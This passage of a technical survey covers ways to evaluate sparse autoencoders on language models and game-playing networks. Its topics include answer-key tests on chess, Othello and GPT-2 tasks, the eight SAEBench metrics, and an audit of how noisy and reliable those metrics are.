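SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the standard measurements, L0 and loss recovered, but the wider ones did better on coverage and reconstruction, which are based on the answer key. Karvonen and colleagues had expected the extra capacity to help, and they count this result in favour of their metrics. However, part of the advantage could come from how the metrics are defined. Coverage is calculated from the best latent for each property, and reconstruction from every latent that is precise enough, so a wider SAE has more chances to score well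 on both.

The new metrics otherwise agreed with the old ones. Both were highest for SAEs at the bend in the curve of loss recovered against L0, the point after which activating more latents adds little to the loss recovered.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are limited to board games and depend on what the researchers know about the games. They also acknowledge that a good score doesn't show that the latents are useful for anything else.

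### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues provide a small test of usefulness within Othello. They replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one and tried to detect the change from the network's activations. Their detector needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation travels from one move to the next,

$$d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_2$$

where $z_t$ is the activation at move $t$, and compares this with the usual distance at the same stage of legal games. Unusually short steps from the suspect move onwards, relative to the steps just before it, count as evidence that the move was illegal.

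Cao and colleagues measured the detector's success by AUROC, the probability that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the detector scored 0.68 on raw activations. They then applied it to the latents of eight kinds of SAE, chosen to have similar L0 values (184 to 260). Several scored higher than the raw activations, and the Gated SAE scored highest, at about 0.75.

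A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94 on a separate set of altered games. SAEs improved a method that uses no labels, but the best result with an SAE was still far below the best without one. Board reconstruction scores for the same eight SAEs varied widely, from 0.46 to 0.94, but Cao and colleagues do not report whether the SAEs that reconstructed boards better also detected illegal moves better.

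### Identifying the indirect object

Tests on indirect object identification check sparse autoencoders against a 2023 study in which Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small picks the name that has appeared only once. The model uses 26 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to ignore it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

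Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, turned this account into an answer key with three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John, who appears twice) and the order in which the names first appear. They then built a supervised dictionary, a set of vectors with one entry for each value of each attribute. The vector for "Mary is the indirect object" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts:

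$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The reconstruction of an activation is the overall average plus three vectors:

$$\hat{a} = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Suppose the overall average is $(1, 1)$, the average when Mary is the indirect object is $(3, 1)$, and the average when John is the subject is $(1, 2)$. Then Mary's vector is $(2, 0)$ and John's is $(0, 1)$. Ignoring name order, the reconstruction for a prompt with both is $(3, 2)$. Replacing Mary with Anna means subtracting Mary's vector and adding Anna's.

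The dictionary is a reference for what an SAE could achieve. Makelov and colleagues compared it with SAEs trained on activations from the task's own prompts and with SAEs trained on activations from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The OpenWebText SAEs are closer to those people use in practice.

### Approximation, control and interpretability

The test of approximation uses the logit difference, which measures how strongly the model prefers the correct name to the other one. It averages about 3.3 on these prompts. A reconstruction is sufficient if putting it in place of the activation preserves the logit difference. It is necessary if removing it does as much damage as replacing the activation with its average over all prompts:

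$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|D_{\text{average}} - D_{\text{removed}}|}{|D_{\text{average}} - D_{\text{original}}|}$$

Here $D$ is the logit difference in each condition. If $D$ is 3.3 originally, 0.3 with the average activation, and 0.9 after removing the reconstruction, the necessity score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3), or 0.8. The supervised dictionary did well on both scores. SAEs trained on task text were clearly worse but still usable, and SAEs trained on web text were even worse.

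The test of control measures whether a small edit can change one attribute. The researchers pair each prompt with a counterpart that differs only in that attribute, such as one with Anna in place of Mary. An algorithm picks a limited number of latents to remove from the original activation or add from the counterpart's, to bring the two activations as close together as possible. The edit succeeds if the model then makes the same prediction as it does with the counterpart's full activation. The latents don't need to have a recognizable meaning.

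With the supervised dictionary, removing one vector and adding another produced the right prediction in more than 80% of cases. SAEs trained on task text could change the name order and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but this took up to six changes. SAEs trained on web text often needed 32 or more, and some of these edits discarded almost the whole reconstruction. The results for the subject are harder to interpret because, at most locations, the model's prediction usually counted as right without any edit.

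Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on task text with decoder directions fixed at their random starting values. Edits made with these SAEs controlled the model about as well on this task as edits made with SAEs that had learned their directions from web text. The researchers didn't tune their SAEs extensively, and most of those trained on web text recovered only 40% to 90% of the loss, so better training might have helped.

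The interpretability test gave more encouraging results. It matches each latent with the description that best fits when it fires, such as "Mary is the indirect object and comes first" or a group of several names. SAEs trained on task text and SAEs trained on web text both had many latents with high F1 scores, and their descriptions matched the known roles of the attention heads. In the SAEs trained on task text, the latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 accounted for much of the model's performance. The SAEs trained on web text did well on interpretability but badly on control, so a good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on the other.

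### Feature occlusion and over-splitting

Makelov and colleagues found two failures in the SAEs trained on task text, both in the query vectors of one name mover head in the eleventh layer. These vectors determine which tokens the head attends to.

These queries contain both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet across a wide range of SAE sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs learned clear latents for many indirect objects but few subjects. Makelov and colleagues call this feature occlusion. They suspected the cause was that the vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. When they shrank the indirect-object part of the activations to test this, the number of subjects with a matching latent rose steadily. A likely reason is that the training loss includes squared error, so a vector of length 1.2 contributes 44% more to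 it than a vector of length 1, regardless of how much each affects the model's output.

The other failure concerns name order, which has only two possible values. The SAEs often used ten or more latents for it, each firing on a small group of prompts with no evident shared meaning. SAEs with different random seeds or training data split the attribute in similar ways more often than chance would predict, so the over-splitting is not only a result of fitting noise.

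Makelov and colleagues then reproduced both failures in toy data. For over-splitting, they drew activations from two round clouds of points, one for each value of a binary attribute. An SAE with enough randomly placed latents reached a lower training loss than one with a single latent for each cloud, whatever the strength of the L1 penalty, so more data would not prevent over-splitting. Reproducing the failures supports using toy data to study their causes, but the toy data did not predict them, because the researchers designed it after seeing the failures in GPT-2.

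### Changing a city's country but not its continent

RAVEL is a benchmark that applies a similar test of control to factual knowledge, and SAEBench later adopted it as one of its scores. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used RAVEL to test whether SAEs separate a city's country from its continent. The researcher runs a prompt about Paris and a prompt about Tokyo through the model, copies the values of selected latents from the Tokyo run into the Paris run, and lets the model continue. If the selected latents hold only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still in Europe.

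An algorithm learns from training examples which latents to copy. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the other. Chaudhary and Geiger used 40 cities with single-token names for which GPT-2 small gives the correct country and continent, which produced 1,600 pairs for each attribute. They compared four public SAEs with individual neurons and with distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that rotates the activation space until some of its coordinates encode only the target attribute.

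The table gives the results for changing the country, in percent. The two accuracies are from layer 1.

| Units copied | Country changed | Continent kept | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 95 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE (ReLU) | 49 | 36 | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo SAE, trained on model outputs | 84 | 24 | 54 | 44 |
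| Apollo SAE, trained on outputs and later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 44 |

The OpenAI SAE, from Gao and colleagues, roughly matches the neurons, and the other three are worse. Matching the neurons is a weak result because a method can score about 70 while barely separating country from continent. The algorithm copied 89% of the neurons to change the country but only 12% to change the continent. In both cases, the country accuracy was above 95% and the continent accuracy was below 50%. Copying nearly all the neurons changes the country, but it preserves the continent only when both cities are on the same one. The OpenAI SAE's accuracies follow the same pattern.

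A low score can also come from poor reconstruction. When Chaudhary and Geiger put the Bloom SAE's reconstruction into layer 1 without copying anything, GPT-2 small got only about half of the facts right. With the OpenAI SAE it got 95% right, so reconstruction error can't explain that SAE's failure to separate country from continent. The model's representations can't explain it either, because DAS found separate linear subspaces for the two facts.

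### Automating the answer key

Making a key by hand first requires a detailed study of the model, so Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the process in *SAGE*. A person still has to choose the task and list its attributes, but software finds where in the model those attributes matter.

It does this by comparing 250 pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute. For each connection between attention heads, it estimates how much the logit difference $L$ would change if the signal $e$ from the first prompt were replaced with the signal $e'$ from the second:

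$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\nabla L(e) + \nabla L(e')\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the rate at which $L$ changes with the signal. Averaging the gradients at both ends makes the estimate more accurate when the rate varies. If $L = e^2$ and the signal $e$ goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The gradient at the start is 2, which gives an estimate of 4. The average gradient is 4, which gives 8. This method needs only a few runs per pair of prompts, instead of a separate experiment for every connection. The software then checks the top candidates by replacing their signals with averages, and builds supervised dictionaries at the ones that pass.

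Makelov and colleagues trained separate SAEs for the parts of each attention head, which would take a lot of compute in a large model. Venhoff and colleagues instead use SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running total to which every head adds its output. They take the latents active in the residual stream, keep those that point in a similar direction to one head's output, and calculate new strengths for them that fit the output as closely as possible. This makes the test practical for public SAEs, but it replaces the strengths computed by the SAE's own encoder. An SAE with good directions and a poor encoder could therefore do better on this test than in normal use.

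In tests on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the automatic dictionaries scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of their edits succeeded. Two public SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, fell short on every test. Even 16 changes to the latents had little effect on the subject or the name order. These results broadly confirm the earlier result for SAEs trained on web text, this time using SAEs that other people had trained. However, the automatic dictionaries aren't identical to the handmade ones. In some of the places the software selected, editing the subject made the model predict a general word such as "the" instead of a name.

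Venhoff and colleagues also applied the method to induction, the task of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, in three models, including Gemma-2-2B. The supervised dictionaries again did well, scoring above 0.9 and succeeding on more than 80% of edits. In the group of edits they highlight for Gemma, SAEs succeeded 40% to 50% of the time with 16 changes. With two changes, an SAE with 65,000 latents succeeded 25% of the time and one with 16,000 about 5%.

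### What the answer keys leave out

The board-game keys give no credit for concepts that the researchers didn't list. Karvonen and colleagues inspected latents and found one that fires for a knight on e2 or e7 and another that fires when a rook threatens a queen anywhere on the board. Both are easy to interpret, but neither matches a single item in the key. The two board metrics also test only whether latents fire at the right times. Copying or editing latents, as in the language tasks, tests whether the model uses them. A network can represent the correct board without using it to choose moves. Cao and colleagues cite a version of the Othello network, trained on championship games, that accepts a move after one sequence of moves but rejects it after another that leads to the same board.

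Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might describe the task equally well with attributes other than their three. They tried other sets without finding a better one, and their test of control doesn't require latents to match the chosen attributes. Chaudhary and Geiger's test covers only one pair of related facts about cities, and the model knows both facts for only a few dozen cities with single-token names. SAGE extends to more models and tasks, but only where the attributes are easy to list and each connection's effect can be estimated accurately.

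All of these tests are limited to concepts that someone can label, and those labels can also be used to train a supervised method. Probes, supervised dictionaries and DAS all beat the SAEs by a wide margin. The strongest case for SAEs is that they might find concepts nobody thought to label, which these tests can't measure directly. Missing so many known concepts is still a bad sign, since there is no obvious reason why an SAE would be better at finding unknown ones.

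The tests also provide little evidence on whether SAE rankings carry over from one setting to another, because the studies compared different sets of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues compared ReLU and Gated SAEs with and without p-annealing. Cao and colleagues reused five SAEs released by Karvonen's team, but again tested them on Othello. Makelov and colleagues trained only ReLU SAEs, and Chaudhary and Geiger compared public SAEs that differed in several ways at once. Width is the only design choice that was varied in a controlled way in both the games and the language tasks. Wider SAEs did better on chess and Othello, and usually did better in SAGE. This is weak evidence that rankings carry over, because wider SAEs give each of these tests more latents to choose from.

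## SAEBench, a set of tests on language models

Answer keys for board games and single language tasks don't carry over to other settings, so researchers have also tried a less ambitious method, in which they train SAEs on ordinary language models and score them using labels from existing datasets. These scores make it easy to compare many designs on the same model, but they cover only a few concepts.

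### Early measures on GPT-2 and GPT-4

In 2024, Gao and colleagues compared SAEs on four measures, one of which was the model's loss with the reconstruction in place of the activation. Another, probe loss, checks whether the SAE has a latent for a concept that the researchers expect the model to represent, such as the sentiment of a text. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification datasets, trained a classifier on every latent separately, and kept the lowest loss for each dataset:

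$$\min_{i,w,b}\ -\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)+(1-y)\log\left(1-\sigma(wz_i+b)\right)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the label, $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ before the activation function, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs, and both did much better than individual entries of the activation. Gao and colleagues called the measure "quite noisy" and thought it needed more and better tasks. The measure also relies on strong assumptions about which concepts a model should have.

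The remaining two measures need no labels. One tests whether a simple text pattern predicts when a latent fires. Gao and colleagues wanted to penalize explanations that are too broad, because an earlier automated score did not. In their example, a latent fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" does well on the earlier score because it predicts every firing, even though it also predicts many that never happen. The last measure removes one latent at a time and estimates what share of the model's output scores change. The share was 10–14% for latents and 60% for individual entries of the activation.

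The best level of sparsity depended on the measure, so no single measure could identify the best SAE. Activating more latents made it harder to predict from text patterns when a latent would fire. But it also improved probe loss and concentrated the effects of removing a latent on fewer outputs, at least until L0, the average number of active latents, came close to the number of dimensions.

### The eight metrics

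SAEBench, from Karvonen and colleagues, combines eight metrics in one program.

| Metric | Data | What the test changes | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Web pages | Replaces the activation with the reconstruction | How much of the model's predictive ability survives |
| Automated interpretability | General text | Nothing | How well a description of a latent predicts when it fires |
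| k-sparse probing | 35 labelled tasks from five datasets | Nothing | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only 1, 2 or 5 latents |
| RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | Copies selected latents from one entity to another | Whether one fact changes while the others stay the same |
| Absorption | Single tokens | Nothing | How much first-letter information sits outside the main latents |
| Unlearning | Questions on hazardous biology | Sets biology latents to negative values | Biology knowledge lost while other knowledge stays intact |
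| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Biographies and product reviews | Sets latents for an unwanted cue to zero | Accuracy that a biased classifier regains |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Biographies and product reviews | Sets the latents for one class to zero | Whether only that class's classifier gets worse |

The automated interpretability test samples 1,000 latents from each SAE. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a description of the latent. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 passages make the latent fire. Ten of these are random, and the latent fires on the other four. Always answering "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so even a useless description can get a fairly high score. For comparison, Chanin measured an average score of 0.84 for a public SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

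The k-sparse probing tasks include identifying a person's profession, the topic of a news article and the programming language of a piece of code. The test averages each latent over the tokens of a text, picks the latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and trains a classifier on only those latents. RAVEL follows the procedure that Chaudhary and Geiger used on GPT-2 small, but with up to 500 entities and more facts about each, such as a laureate's field and country of birth.

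The absorption metric uses spelling because the first letter of a token is easy to label. It trains a linear probe on the model's activations for each letter and finds the SAE's main latent for that letter, or several main latents if extra ones clearly improve detection. On each token that the probe classifies correctly, the test checks whether the main latents account for all of the activation's component along the probe's direction. If they don't, the score is the share that comes from other latents:

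$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

Suppose that, for the token "short", the "starts with S" latent contributes 2 to the activation's component along the probe's direction for S, and a latent for the word "short" contributes 6. The absorption score is then 6/(2 + 6), or 0.75. SAEBench averages this score over tokens and subtracts the result from 1, so that higher is better. The published settings don't require an absorbing latent to point closely along the probe's direction, so latents that overlap with it slightly by chance also count.

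Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) developed the unlearning test in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. The method selects latents that fire often on texts related to biological weapons but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and sets them to a fixed negative value whenever they fire. Setting them to zero is not enough. On one question about bats and antibiotic resistance, the model still gave the right answer a probability of more than 99% when a latent for evolution and adaptation was set to zero. When the latent was set to about −20, the model gave a wrong answer just as high a probability.

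SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE. It discards those that lower accuracy on unrelated subjects below 99%, then keeps the one that removes the most biology knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, it uses only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

SCR automates a method called SHIFT, from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Suppose a developer wants to classify biographies by whether the subject is a professor or a nurse, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. A linear classifier trained on this data learns to use both profession and gender, since each predicts the label perfectly. It makes mistakes on a balanced set that also contains female professors and male nurses.

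In SHIFT, a person inspects the latents that most affect the classifier and removes those unrelated to the profession. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, one latent fires on female-related words in biographies of women, so the researchers removed it. Another fires on words such as "nurse" and "RN", which are relevant to the task.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a formula. They train a second classifier to detect gender and give each latent an attribution score:

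$$I = (d \cdot P)\,(\bar{h}_{\text{women}} - \bar{h}_{\text{men}})$$

Here $d$ is the latent's decoder direction, $P$ contains the gender classifier's weights, and $\bar{h}$ is the latent's average activation on each group's biographies. Suppose the latent for female words has a dot product of 0.8 with the gender classifier and averages 3 for women and 0.5 for men. Its score is 0.8 × (3 − 0.5) = 2. A nursing latent with a dot product of 0.1 and averages of 1.2 for women and 1.0 for men scores 0.02.

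The test sets the latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, to zero and runs the original biased classifier again without retraining it. The final score is the share of the possible improvement that this achieves on the balanced set:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession without the gender bias. If the biased classifier gets 65% right, the oracle gets 95%, and removing 20 latents raises the biased classifier to 80%, the SCR score is 15/30, or 0.5. If removing the latents instead lowered accuracy to 62%, because they also carried information about profession, the score would be −0.1. SAEBench uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the unwanted cue is sentiment.

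The automated version loses one advantage of SHIFT, in which a person needs no examples that separate gender from profession and only has to recognize what a latent stands for. The gender classifier in SCR needs such examples, because otherwise it would learn the same mixture as the biased classifier. Someone who had them could often label the professions too and train an unbiased classifier directly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues also tested a version closer to SHIFT, in which a language model decides which latents to remove. They report a correlation of 0.81 between SCR scores with and without this filtering, so skipping it may affect how SAEs compare less than it changes the task.

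The score also depends on how many latents the test removes. In the 2024 work, the researchers raised the number until the SAEs differed significantly, so it is less surprising that the metric distinguished them. SAEBench reports results for 20 latents, which a person could practically inspect. The designs' relative performance is similar between 5 and 50 latents but changes at 500.

TPP extends the idea to data without a built-in bias. It trains one classifier for each of five professions, removes the latents most important to one of them, and compares the damage:

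$$\text{TPP} = \text{average drop for the targeted class} - \text{average drop for the other classes}$$

If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 3, those latents' contribution is 0.17. The test repeats this with five product categories. In SCR and TPP, the researchers add the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activation, so what an SAE fails to reconstruct doesn't lower its score.

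### The SAEs in the comparison

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated, p-annealing and Matryoshka. They trained each design at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six L0 targets from 20 to 640. Designs that control sparsity through a penalty can miss their targets, so actual L0 values reach about 1,000. They trained all the SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Running the whole benchmark on one SAE with 16,000 latents takes just under two hours on a consumer GPU, after about two and a half hours of one-time preparation.

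The researchers focus on Gemma because several metrics depend on the model clearly representing concepts such as professions, which Pythia is less likely to do.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

At the largest width and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. In an online summary, Karvonen and colleagues call them only "near best" on sparse probing. Their lead on absorption and SCR was 30–40%. The lead shrinks or disappears at smaller widths, and Matryoshka SAEs are often no better than the others at an L0 above 200. But on reconstruction at an L0 below 100, they came fifth of seven, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, so a researcher who compared only reconstruction would have rejected the design that did best at separating concepts.

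*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which covers the same layer of the same model, also reports less absorption despite worse reconstruction. Gemma Scope 2, a later public collection of SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models, uses a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

The five designs between Matryoshka and ReLU were often hard to tell apart. ReLU SAEs came last on loss recovered, absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, but at an L0 above 200 they had the best results on probing with a single latent. In the version of the benchmark that the same team had published three months earlier, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs. After the researchers improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most. The researchers believe the earlier result came from a large number of dead latents, so a comparison between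 designs can depend on how well each one was trained.

Increasing an SAE's width from 4,000 to 65,000 latents generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability. But absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR scores fell for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting lowers the SCR scores. In a wide SAE, the information about gender may be spread over so many narrow latents that removing 20 of them leaves much of it in place. Matryoshka SAEs have to keep some general latents, which would explain why their SCR scores generally rose with width.

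Two other explanations are possible. Removing a fixed number of latents removes a smaller fraction of a wider SAE, but most designs still did worse at larger widths when the researchers varied the number from 5 to 500. Wider SAEs may also need more training than the 500 million tokens that every SAE received. Undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the original Gemma Scope SAEs trained for longer and also did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP at larger widths, up to a million latents. Matryoshka may not be the only exception, because an appendix shows that ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, though from a much lower starting point.

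The best L0 depended on the metric. Automated interpretability scores were often highest at a low L0. Reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP improved as more latents became active, and absorption decreased. RAVEL and TPP scores were even better at an L0 above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200. Sparse probing and SCR tended to peak at a moderate L0. The difference between SCR and TPP is surprising because they use the same datasets and nearly the same procedure. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent, but this doesn't explain why SCR is different. They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

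SAEBench does not combine its eight metrics into one score because users have different priorities and the metrics differ in scale and noise. Counts of how many metrics each type of SAE wins also need caution. All five metrics that Matryoshka SAEs won concern how cleanly latents match or separate concepts, and three of them (sparse probing, SCR and TPP) share two datasets. A benchmark with more measures of reconstruction and fewer of separation would have given a different count for the same SAEs.

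### How close the metrics come to real uses

Most of the eight metrics are diagnostic and use tasks with little practical value in themselves, such as making a dentist classifier less accurate or finding the first letter of a word. The first-letter task also doesn't show how often absorption affects the concepts people want to monitor. Unlearning and spurious correlation removal (SCR) are closest to practical tasks.

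The data are narrow even for these two. Unlearning relies on one set of questions because Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on the others to show a loss of knowledge. SCR and TPP each use two datasets, and Chanin has since advised against both metrics as unreliable. The metrics that depend on labels all examine only a small fraction of an SAE's latents.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that methods without SAEs do better on several of the tasks, but they give a figure only for RAVEL. There, a supervised method based on distributed alignment search scores 0.87. Chanin measured 0.71 for a public SAE on Gemma-2-2B. SCR measures progress among SAEs, and its developers did not set out to compete with other ways of removing a concept from a classifier.

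Farrell and colleagues compared unlearning with SAEs to Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights. The SAE method leaves the original knowledge in the weights and only changes how the model uses it. Both methods lowered accuracy on the biology questions to a similar level. SAEs did more damage to performance on unrelated subjects, though they seemed to raise the loss on ordinary web text less. A later paper, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), claims that a modified SAE procedure retains more harmless knowledge than RMU. Both comparisons rely on multiple-choice questions, which can misrepresent what a model still knows. After RMU, one of the models in Farrell's study chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from a bias toward A.

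The usual baseline for sparse probing is a classifier that uses the same number of activation entries instead of SAE latents. On Gemma-2-2B, this baseline scores 0.65, and every SAE does significantly better. But someone who wanted to detect a concept would normally train a probe on the whole activation. Karvonen and colleagues trained such a probe in a side experiment on another model, Pythia-1B, and it reached 94% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 84% on a copy of the model with random weights, so much of the information needed for these tasks is available from the words themselves.

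SCR's single number also leaves out a classifier's accuracy on the group it classifies worst, which a developer would need to know before using it. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) applied the full SHIFT method with an ordinary SAE to the professor and nurse problem. The corrected classifier identified the profession correctly in 88.5% of cases, and its output matched gender in 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. But accuracy was only 76% for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession.

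## How reliable the SAEBench scores are

Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight SAEBench metrics, but that means little unless the metrics measure quality and do so consistently. In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of six of its scores. Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B, so he listed five properties that any good metric should have:

- It follows the SAE's true quality in settings where that quality is known.
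- It rises as an SAE trains.
- It gives the same SAE nearly the same score whatever random seed the evaluation uses.
- It separates different SAEs by much more than its own random variation.
- It ranks SAEs the same way under settings that should be interchangeable.

No single set of SAEs can test all five, so Chanin ran each metric repeatedly on one SAE, scored other SAEs at many points during training, and rebuilt some of the metrics on synthetic data with known features.

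Five of the six scores are sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). The sixth is sae-probes, a version of sparse probing added to SAEBench after publication. It uses 113 datasets instead of five and sets the strength of the probe's sparsity penalty by trying several values on held-out data (cross-validation). Chanin left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure, and unlearning because it needs chat models.

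### Repeat runs on one SAE

For the first check, Chanin ran every evaluation five times, with different seeds, on a public 65,000-latent JumpReLU SAE from the Gemma Scope collection. The SAE never changed, so any difference between runs is noise in the metric. "Top-50" means the test removes 50 latents.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean | Smallest reliable difference |
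|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
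| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP top-500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column applies when someone runs a metric once on each of two SAEs. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. With $\sigma$ known, a difference would have to exceed 1.96 times that amount to be significant at the 95% level. Here $\sigma$ is only an estimate $s$ from five runs, so the multiplier comes from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom and rises to 2.776:

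$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR top-500, this gives 3.93 × 0.022, or about 0.086. If one SAE scores 0.35 and another 0.43, a single run of each can't show that the second is better.

The percentages exaggerate how much the metrics differ in noise. TPP top-50 and SCR top-500 have almost the same standard deviation, but the TPP score is close to zero, so its noise looks much larger. Probing accuracy's noise looks smaller because even guessing gets half of the answers right on balanced data. Comparing the noise with the differences researchers report is more useful. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs led by 30–40% on SCR with 20 latents removed. The Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.263 at that setting with a standard deviation of 0.008, so a 30% lead would be about 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.03. Noise in the evaluation can't explain that lead, though it could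 easily explain smaller gaps between the designs in the middle of the ranking.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE, it becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

where $t_{2S-2}$ is the 95% multiplier for $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. The audit gives the result as 1.6$s$ for three runs and 1.0$s$ for five, but its formula actually produces about 2.27$s$ and 1.46$s$. For SCR top-500, three runs of each SAE would therefore reveal a difference of 0.050, and five runs a difference of 0.032.

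Chanin repeated the check on a narrower Gemma Scope SAE and on public SAEs for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Probing and automated interpretability scores again varied by no more than about 1%, while SCR and TPP scores varied more. He estimates that the standard deviations differ by up to a factor of two between SAEs, but for SCR top-500 they range from 0.007 on Llama to 0.060 on GPT-2. The GPT-2 threshold would be 0.24, higher than the score itself. The thresholds therefore need to be recalculated for each SAE, as he also recommends.

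RAVEL's disentanglement score has low noise because the errors in its two component accuracies almost cancel. SAEBench calls these accuracies cause (changing the target fact) and isolation (preserving the others), and defines disentanglement as their average. The audit describes the three scores differently, but its numbers fit SAEBench's definition, since the average of 0.676 for cause and 0.736 for isolation is 0.706. Cause and isolation each have a standard deviation of nearly 0.02, while their average has one of 0.001, so runs in which the edits change the target fact more often must also disturb the other facts more often.

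### Scores during training

For the second check, Chanin trained four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with an L0 of 50 or 100, and all had about 33,000 latents. He saved each one at 28 points during training and ran the metrics on the saved copies.

Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement improved during training. The top-500 SCR and TPP scores fell for all four SAEs. TPP rose when the test removed 10 latents or fewer and fell when it removed 50 or more. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at the usual setting of 10 latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. At the faster rate, the score would drop by about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens that the trend covers, about half of the 0.17 that the 65,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE scored.

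Chanin takes the decline to mean that the metrics favour untrained SAEs over trained ones. This claim goes beyond his evidence, because the trends leave out the untrained starting point and the first 100 million tokens. In another of his experiments, a random SAE scored about zero on SCR top-10.

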